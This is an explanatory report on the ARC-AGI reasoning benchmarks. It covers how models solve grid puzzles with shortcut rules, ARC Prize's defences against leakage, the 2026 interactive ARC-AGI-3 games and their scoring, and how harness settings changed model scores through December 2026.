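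Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles and trained a small network of 18 million parameters from scratch on three examples of each. It got 17.6% of new test inputs right. The same design trained on 24 examples of each got 77.4%, better than any of the pretrained language models they tested. By Chollet's formula, the second network isn't necessarily more intelligent than the first, since it had eight times the experience. But the additional examples followed exactly the same rules as the test inputs, so they helped more directly than puzzles that merely resembled the test would.

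### Right answers from the wrong rules

After any kind of preparation, it is unclear what a model has learned. ARC Prize scores only the output grid, and a solver can draw the right grid using a rule that just happens to work. Beger and colleagues examined the rules themselves in their main study, first released as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 test items in the ARC style, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers gave the items to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, as digits and as images. Each model had one attempt, and had to produce the output grid and state in plain words the rule it had used. The team then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations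 but missed the idea, and those that were wrong. They compared the results with answers and rules that online participants had given in an earlier study, working from pictures.

| Solver | Correct grids from digits | Correct grids from images | Correct grids that rested on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
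| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% |

The models in the table worked at medium effort and could run Python code. Their shares of unintended or wrong rules come from the runs with digits.

In one puzzle, the solver must return whichever colour lies in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted every demonstration and gave the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. In another puzzle, the solver must delete the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and delete the first two. This also fitted the demonstrations, but it produced a wrong grid. More generally, people's rules tended to mention objects, shapes and lines, and the models' rules cells, rows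 and values.

On accuracy alone, o3 with digits slightly outscored people. When only correct answers with the intended rule are counted, o3's score drops to about 55% and people's to about 68%. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and if none of those were the intended rule, people's score would be about 54%. So people were probably ahead, but the gap might be small.

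The comparison is also weak because people saw colours and could not have used the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tried giving people the digits. But they argue against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score on digits, and the shortcuts do undermine that inference, whatever people would have done with the digits.

A model's stated rule also may not be the one it followed. The rule agreed with the grid in more than 90% of the cases the team examined, which is evidence that the model followed it but not proof. Two annotators agreed on the classification about 85% of the time. When the team ran 48 of the items three times, the overall rates were stable, but only about 55% of them received the same classification in all three runs. The overall percentages are therefore more trustworthy than any single example.

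With images, accuracy tended to understate o3's understanding rather than overstate it. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items but drew the correct grid for only 29.2%. That fits Bober-Irizar's view that trouble reading the grids, not trouble reasoning about them, held earlier models back.

All three models date from 2025, before any system passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and ConceptARC's puzzles are simpler than ARC's. ConceptARC's puzzles have also been public since 2023, which is partly why Mondorf and colleagues wrote 1,600 new ones on the same 16 concepts. They reviewed every new puzzle by hand. Eight reasoning models with freely downloadable weights averaged 54.4% on the original set and 31.2% on the new one. Leakage could explain some of the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty. For instance, the new counting puzzles require the solver to paint the count as stripes over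 the input grid, whereas the old ones usually require a separate bar.

The study's most useful feature is that each puzzle has ten test inputs, whereas an ARC task usually has one or two. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input for 93% of the puzzles and all ten for only 23%. If each answer had independently had a 63.5% chance of being right, the model would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles, so it evidently found the full rule for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others. On an ARC task with one test input, a partial rule often earns full marks.

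Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence in the models' favour. They looked at the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples, and measured whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity. The result peaked at 73.4%, compared with 50% expected by chance, and at 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model seems to represent operations in a general way, which memorized answers would not explain. The study leaves open whether the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

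### ARC Prize's defences

ARC Prize first protected its test by hiding the tasks, and its newer measures concern how it runs the test. In November 2025 it launched ARC Prize Verified, which certifies scores on hidden tasks and gives model makers a badge to display. ARC Prize (2025) explained that companies had begun announcing their own scores at product launches and startups had used theirs to raise money, although these scores were based on different data and prompts.

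ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* bars models from searching the web during the test, since a search query could expose a puzzle. ARC Prize tests commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has reason to build models that work well in general. It promises a new version of the test roughly every year. If it finds that somebody has targeted the evaluation sets, it may remove the scores, say so publicly and ban the offender.

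It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. It accepts an outside submission if the two differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A gap that shrinks over time may mean that the hidden tasks are leaking. This is a sensible check for leakage, but it cannot detect training on look-alike tasks, which would raise both scores together, or methods designed around the format. For ARC-AGI-3, even the expected direction of the gap is unclear, because the policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as easier.

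A different defence is to make the hidden tasks unlike the public ones. ARC Prize did this with ARC-AGI-3, deliberately leaving many of the mechanics in the 110 hidden games out of the 25 public ones. A company that generated millions of variations on the public games would be practising for a somewhat different test. This addresses the cause that ARC Prize identified, and looks more promising than policing.

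A panel of outside academics reviews the process. It includes Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, and Mitchell, whose group published the evidence of overfitting to digits. ARC Prize announced in 2025 that the panel would audit its verification, but the current policy describes a high-level review that doesn't cover individual results. Even a full audit of ARC Prize wouldn't show what a company trained on, which is the main problem, because the company holds those records. Look-alike training isn't against the rules unless ARC Prize chooses to regard it as targeting the evaluation sets.

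The other difficulty is that ARC Prize takes money from the labs it grades. Alongside the panel, it announced that five leading AI labs had become sponsors, its first donations from such companies, to pay for more and better games in ARC-AGI-3. It promises that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and it lists them publicly. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. These rules are reasonable, but ARC Prize still depends on the labs for donations, computing credits, early access to unreleased models, and much of the attention its scores receive.

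Chollet and Knoop also have an interest in saying that the large labs' methods fall short, because they founded their own AI company, Ndea. Sponsorship doesn't seem to have softened ARC Prize's criticism much so far. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists Google as a $100,000 sponsor, yet ARC Prize published a Google model's reasoning as its evidence of overfitting.

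## ARC-AGI-3, the interactive games of March 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It kept the coloured grids but replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without stated rules or goals. At launch, every leading commercial model scored below 0.5%.

Training on look-alike puzzles was one reason ARC Prize switched to games. But it had already released three games as a preview in July 2025, and it had a more basic objection to puzzles. A grid puzzle gives the solver all the relevant information at the start, and the goal is always to fill in the missing grid. ARC Prize argued that such static tests cannot cover the full range of intelligence, because people learn by acting on their surroundings and seeing what happens.

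The start screen in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game* lists the controls and adds: "You need to play the game to discover controls, rules, and goal." The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that this requires:

- Exploration means finding things out by acting, since the game comes with no worked examples.
- Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what the next move will do. The grid puzzles already tested this.
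- Goal-setting means working out which state of the game is worth reaching.
- Planning and execution means choosing a series of moves that leads there, and changing the plan when a move has an unexpected result.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game takes its controls from the same small set: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

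### A walk through one game

The public game ls20 is a good example. (ARC Prize gives the games four-character codes because a descriptive name would be a hint.) Its first level shows a floor of square tiles from above. On the floor are a blue and orange block, a white plus and a black box with a blue shape inside. Another shape sits in a corner of the screen, and there is a coloured bar near the edge. A typical player might proceed like this:

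1. Press an arrow key. The block moves one tile and the bar gets shorter, so the block is probably the player's piece and the bar probably counts the remaining moves.
2. Take the block to the box, which looks like a destination. The box doesn't open.
3. Try the plus, six tiles from the start. When the block reaches it, the shape in the corner changes.
4. Once the shape in the corner matches the one in the box, go back to the box. The block can now enter, and the level ends.

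The player learns for certain what the goal was only at the end. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reproduces part of an AI agent's log from the same level. The agent's software assigned an 80% probability to the block being the player's piece and 75% to the bar showing the moves left. The agent pressed "up" to check, and the block moved five cells, which is one tile.

Later levels add complications. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview version, in which the second level introduced pickups that restore moves, the third required colours to match as well, and the last showed only part of the map. The version released in 2026 has seven levels.

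People do much of this almost without noticing. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, tried to hand-code solutions to ls20 and another preview game. About 80% of his code went into reading the screen. Even a simple function that counted the remaining moves relied on his knowledge that a row of dots stood for moves and would shrink over time.

People still need a lot of trial and error to learn the rules. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had 64 paid participants think aloud as they played the 25 public games, and analysed the 144 plays that participants finished. On average, players made about 91 moves between first triggering a mechanic and showing that they understood it, though some of that delay may be because people understand things before they say them. When people were looking for information, about 41% of their moves tried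 something unfamiliar without a hypothesis, compared with 11% for AI agents.

### How ARC Prize built the games

An in-house studio wrote the games, which could draw only on core knowledge. They therefore contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Every game has several mechanics and at least six levels. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The studio considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

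The preview had shown that a player could win some games through luck and persistence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner of the accompanying contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Its small neural network learned which moves changed the screen, concentrated on those, and used about 256,000 moves to finish 18 levels. ARC Prize therefore ran random players on the new games for up to a million moves. It wanted a random player to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but made an exception for tutorials. On the first level of ls20, a random player wins once in 355 tries.

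The studio produced 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each one, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. It sent the others back to their designers for changes. The final test has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

### The human testers

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, from a range of occupations, for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They knew which controls a game used but not its rules. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard limit of 30. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones.

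ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's selection rule guaranteed the 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, gives results for each public game. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. If the hidden games are harder, as the technical report says, people probably finished them even less often.

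### How the scoring works

Earlier versions of ARC-AGI counted correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also measures action efficiency, meaning how few moves the AI needs compared with a person playing for the first time. The technical report gives this formula:

```
level score   S = min(1.0, h / a)²
game score    E = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + ... + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
total score   T = average of E over all games
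```

Here *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline for the level, *a* is the number of moves the AI took, and *n* is the number of levels. A level the AI doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves that act on the game count, so a model isn't penalized for reasoning at length between them.

If the baseline is 20 moves, an AI that also takes 20 scores 100% for the level. If it takes 30, it scores (20/30)², or 44%. At 40 moves it scores 25%, and at 100 moves it scores 4%.

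Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game, while a player can sometimes pass the tutorial by luck. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score, so an AI that finishes only the first four cannot score more than 66.7%. In ls20, which has seven levels, the first is worth 1/28 of the score and the last is worth a quarter, so an AI that matches the human baseline on the first level and then gets stuck scores 3.6%.

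ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as people need for a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A level finished just before the cut-off would earn only 4%, so the rule lowers a model's score on that level only slightly. But the model can no longer reach the later levels, which carry more weight.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of moves among the human testers. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced it with the median among players who finished the level, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). When the number of those players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values.

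Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 20, 30, 36 and 50 moves. The old baseline would be 20 and the new one 30, so an AI that took 40 moves would now earn 56% instead of 25%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the April changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best possible result unattainable, so a baseline set by one of the fastest players partly measured luck. ARC Prize had also capped each level at 100%, so a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, and fell short on that one, would still score below 100% overall. It raised the cap to 115% per level, so a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly weak result on another, although the score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%. According to ARC Prize, the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a point.

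The published table of human plays implies that an average person would score at most about 64% on the public games. This limit assumes that every player matched the baseline on each level they finished, and that players outside the ten listed for each game did as well as the table allows. The true average must be lower, because many players needed more moves than the baseline. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto claimed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, which is far too high for the people ARC Prize tested.

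### Scores from March to July 2026

| Model | When tested | Score on semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |

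Scores below 1% mean the models rarely got past the first level or two. For example, Opus 4.7 won the first level of the public game ka59 in 37 moves and scored 2.04% on that game. The GPT-5.5 run cost around $10,000, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

### What 160 replays showed

ARC-AGI-3 records every move, so it is possible to see where a model went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the public games. ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common error patterns.

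In the most common failure, the model identified what a single action did but not what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turned the bucket and the key that applied the paint, but it never used them together.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout and scored zero.

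In the remaining pattern, the model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 believing that a click teleported its character. The rule was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was easy enough to win anyway. On the second level the model kept clicking targets and never recovered.

The two models also failed in different ways that their scores don't reflect. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and keep to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't act on them. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect the game depends on, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

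ARC Prize blamed the analogies on training data, but people make them too. Liu and colleagues found comparisons with things outside the game in 26% of the human plays they studied and 22% of successful plays by AI agents. One person playing bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. So the models' mistake was probably holding on to a bad analogy rather than making one. But the study included only people who finished, so it may have missed some who never gave up a wrong idea.

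ARC Prize did not report how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize analysed a separate run designed to make the model describe its thinking. That run may not match what happened in the scored run.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% at a cost of close to $20,000. That was 18 times GPT-5.5's score from about three months earlier. Alberto reports that it was the first leading model verified to have finished an ARC-AGI-3 game. According to the ARC Prize findings he quotes, it almost always worked out the main mechanics and failed later, when a plan needed many steps. In lp85, for example, it identified the need to move one tile out of the way before moving another. That is a clear advance on the failures in the 160 replays, where the models often had no correct theory to plan with.

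Alberto found the 7.8% score terrible compared with people but remarkable compared with other models. He took it to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten, but the score combines levels finished with moves used, so it could also reflect partial progress in many games. He noted that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year, and they did so by September.

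### Objections to the scoring

Critics objected early on that the squared penalty was too harsh. *ARC-AGI-3* answers that a plain ratio would give half marks to an AI that needed twice as many moves as a person, and so would not separate near-human play from clearly worse play. ARC Prize adapted the formula from a robot navigation measure that also rewards short routes. ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than people, but later admitted this was wrong for the leading models.

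The squaring makes low scores look worse, but it doesn't explain them. The cut-off limits a finished level to about five times the human number of moves, so squaring can reduce its score by at most a factor of five. Without the squaring, GPT-5.5 would have scored no more than about 2%.

The human baseline drew stronger criticism, which the April change only partly addressed. In *momom2's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measurements to get the result it wanted. People score 100% by definition, momom2 objected, because ARC Prize keeps only games that some people finish and sets the baseline from those who did. This is a fair criticism of the contrast, because a comparison on equal terms would put the average tester somewhere below 64%. But the models would still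 have scored close to zero, and the gap between 64% and 0.4% is large enough to support ARC Prize's main claim about the models of March 2026.

momom2 also complained that the cap hides superhuman play. ARC Prize's reason for having one is that an AI might find a trick that ends a 20-move level in two moves, and without a cap this one level would dominate the game's score. That is sensible, and anyone who wants to know whether an AI plays better than people can compare the move counts directly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* raised a more practical problem, that the new scores cannot be compared with those on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A drop from above 90% on one version to below 1% on the next reflects a different scale as well as a harder test.

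The longest argument concerned the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and should try to win. The models got no tools, and only a model's last reply carried over to the next turn, so that reply had to include anything the model would need later. The human players had no code interpreter or notepad either, and ARC Prize says that they and the models received identical information.

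People and models receive the same information, but people can use it more easily. They see a picture and remember earlier moves without effort, while a model receives thousands of numbers for each frame. Each 64-by-64 frame has more than four times as many cells as the largest grid in the older puzzles, and Bober-Irizar found that language models did worse on those puzzles as the grids grew.

ARC Prize answered that a future AGI should not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task. It wanted to measure the model, not the skill of whoever built the software around it. It also offered evidence from harnesses that it had hired researchers to build using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that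 let it search its own history with Python code. On bp35 it scored 0% either way.

ARC Prize concluded that the format did not hold models back, and that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unseen games. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers had not built their harness around tr87, so its success did carry over to at least one unseen game, though not to bp35. A model that scores 97% with better access to its own history already has most of the reasoning the game requires, which a score of 0% does not show.

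ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for results with custom harnesses. It doesn't verify these results by default, and it warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards AGI. It expects the best general ideas to be built into the models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objected that the simple setup had held back GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that custom harnesses were not allowed but general settings available to every customer were.

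## How the software around a model changed its ARC-AGI-3 score, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's test software had made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. Later tests largely supported the complaint. Between September and December, leading models scored 16 to 48 points higher with one of ARC Prize's two setups than with the other.

### What a model can remember during a game

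A language model has no memory between requests, so it chooses each move using only the text the harness sends it. A game can last hundreds of moves, and each one produces a new screen of 4,096 cells, so the full record soon gets too long to send. The harness's designer has to decide what to keep from earlier moves, how to shorten it when it no longer fits, and whether the model may run code.

ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps past screens and the model's visible replies but discards the private reasoning before each reply. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest turns. At one character per cell, that leaves room for about 42 screens. Players in Liu and colleagues' study took about 91 moves to understand a mechanic. A model learning at that pace would lose the first clue long before it worked out the rule, unless it had written the clue down.

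The Provider Adapter, whose scores ARC Prize began reporting in September, uses features that AI companies build for their own products. It sends the private reasoning back to the model with each request. When the record gets too long, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction.

Some outside researchers also let the model run code. The Duke University harness lets a model search its history in Python. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with it, the model used about as many moves as people did in the three public games that the harness's builders worked with.

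*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when forgetting affects a model's performance. A small OpenAI model saw a fact early in an artificial task and later had to pick it from ten options. With the full record, it was right in all 200 trials. When the harness dropped the old turns, it was right in only 15, about what guessing would give, but it was right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again. Both situations occur in ARC-AGI-3 games, where the current board is always visible but the plan behind an earlier move is gone once the harness discards it. A player can press a key again to see what it does, but that uses up a move, and extra moves lower the score.

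### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on each move in the Standard harness because it had to work out the game again every time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and used compaction instead of dropping old turns, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

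OpenAI tested its own model and published only the combined effect of the two changes. But both settings were ordinary parts of its products, so Chollet allowed them. In his reply, quoted by The Decoder, he saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use different settings, but accepted it as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

A few days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test, nearly four times GPT-5.6's record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says it solved five games that no model had solved before. OpenAI's 38.3% was higher, but it came from the public games, while Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones. Without the new settings, GPT-5.6 had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the settings had raised its semi-private score in the same proportion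 as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, more than GPT-5.6 scored even with both settings on.

### Custom harnesses on the public games

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists a score of 100% on the public games for NVIDIA's agent AVO, running Opus 5. The gap between 30% and 100% overstates what the software contributed, because the two scores come from different sets of games. Anyone can play the public games, study the replays and adjust a harness until it wins, and many of the hidden games' mechanics never appear in the public ones. NVIDIA's result therefore shows that Opus 5 could master those 25 games with enough help, but not how the same agent would do on unseen games.

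Even so, the difference between the sets cannot explain the whole gain. *PRO-LONG*, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition. It gives an ordinary coding agent a complete log of what it has seen and done, which the agent searches with code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports 42.4% on one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored no more than 0.5% in ARC Prize's tests in March. With GPT-5.5 it reached 41.2%, against 0.43% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6's scores on the two sets differed by less than a factor of two, so most of a gain of more than eightyfold must come from the software. The models that scored near zero in March could already do much of the reasoning.

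Researchers disagree about which parts of a harness help. *PRO-LONG* found that full access to the log added 18 points over the same kind of agent without a log, and that note-taking tools added little. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) found a larger benefit from a memory system than *PRO-LONG* did from note-taking tools. Its agents, using GPT-5.5 on the public games, scored 50.2% with the system and 38.4% when they kept plain text files instead. An agent that can search the whole log may need notes less.

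Memory of other games seems to matter less than memory of the current one. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of levels by itself and 65.8% inside a harness. It still solved 65.8% when the researchers wiped what the harness had stored, so the gain came from how the model played in the harness rather than from lessons saved from earlier games.

Memory and code tools aren't enough if the model or the harness is weak. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to play the public games using memory and code tools, and it scored 5.2% in May, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

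### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September, ARC Prize reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both of its setups, the Standard harness and the adapter, on the same 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before each reply. The best run cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $18,817 in the adapter. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

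| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less at every effort level. Lower effort usually made a run more expensive, probably because the model then needed more moves and had to reread its record at each one. On games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

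The bottom row is the most surprising. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" means the model did almost no private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, and most of the gain from 35.2% in the Standard harness to 96.7% would come from compaction or from the format in which the adapter passes the conversation along. Individual scores also seem noisy, since Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.

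Much of the coverage compared scores obtained with different software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, and news reports compared this with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness, and admitted that her own outlet, The Next Web, had made the same comparison at launch. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, an eightfold gain, whereas the mismatched figures imply a nearly thirteenfold one.

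There is no equally clean comparison for the adapter. The closest figure for GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games. ARC Prize's results table gives one score per model, with GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column, and doesn't name the harness, so readers can easily repeat the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses.

### Which part of the adapter helps

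Lencevicius tried to separate the adapter's components with a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. Each setup changed one feature of the setup before it:

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, which drops old turns and invites notes | 9.2% |
| Summarizes old turns instead of dropping them | 63.1% |
| Also removes the invitation to take notes | 36.3% |
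| Provider Adapter, which also keeps the private reasoning | 71.8% |

Replacing deletion with a summary closed 86% of the gap without access to private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and keeping the reasoning more than offset that loss.

These numbers are uncertain, as Lencevicius says. Each is based on one counted run per game, and the games were chosen because the adapter was known to help on them. On one game, the Standard harness scored 58% in one run and 18% in another. The large effect of summaries is the most reliable finding. The estimated contribution of private reasoning depends heavily on which of two runs of a single game is counted.

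ARC Prize's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games are consistent with the idea that losing memory hurts the model most late in a game. Of the first two levels in each game, the model cleared 39 of the 47 it reached in the Standard harness and 47 of 50 in the adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 in the Standard harness and 63 of 75 in the adapter. It finished nine games in the adapter and none in the Standard harness. But a run ends at the first level the model fails, so these counts partly reflect where each run stopped.

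### Astra's moves and notes

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so by this measure Astra learned the games from less experience than the typical successful player. Its score alone could not show this, because the formula limits the credit for beating the baseline.

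Contrary to its earlier expectation, ARC Prize found an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness give some idea of how it did this. It tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented during play. In the game s5i5, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` as a plan for moving two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and compact.

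A model's notes on a game are better evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a grid puzzle, which a model can get with a rule that happens to fit. In a game, a false rule tends to fail on a later level, as happened after Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 by mistake. The notes may still omit part of what determines the model's moves.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the *PRO-LONG* harness, where it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. It then wrote programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

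### What the games cost people and Astra

ARC Prize's human testers earned a base rate of $115 per session and attempted about nine games in each, or about $12.78 per game before bonuses. Astra's run with the adapter, which scored 99.9%, cost about $342 per game across the 55 semi-private games, 27 times as much as a human tester. Its run in the Standard harness, which scored 62.7%, cost about $475 per game, 37 times as much as a human tester.

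This exaggerates the gap, because people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If the same share applies to the semi-private games, ARC Prize paid about $35 for each game a person finished. Astra finished nearly all of its games in the adapter, so it cost about ten times as much per finished game.

ARC Prize offers another comparison that favours people far more. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at electricity prices the energy it uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit, so a fair comparison would need Astra's electricity use. For choosing between hiring a person and running the model, the relevant figures are $35 and $342.

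### The record in December

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures for the Standard harness come from Faisal. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but Faisal's 81.2% is better because it is more precise and comes from coverage of ARC Prize's year-end results. Either would be the highest Standard score. ARC Prize doesn't label the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that score is so far above the model's Standard result that it must come from the adapter.

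The best models all score between 97.5% and 100% with the adapter, so it no longer separates them. The Standard harness still separates them, and it ranks them differently. Fable 5.2 is behind GPT-6.2 with the adapter but 11 points ahead of it in the Standard harness. Less capable models score far below 100% in every reported setup. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November.

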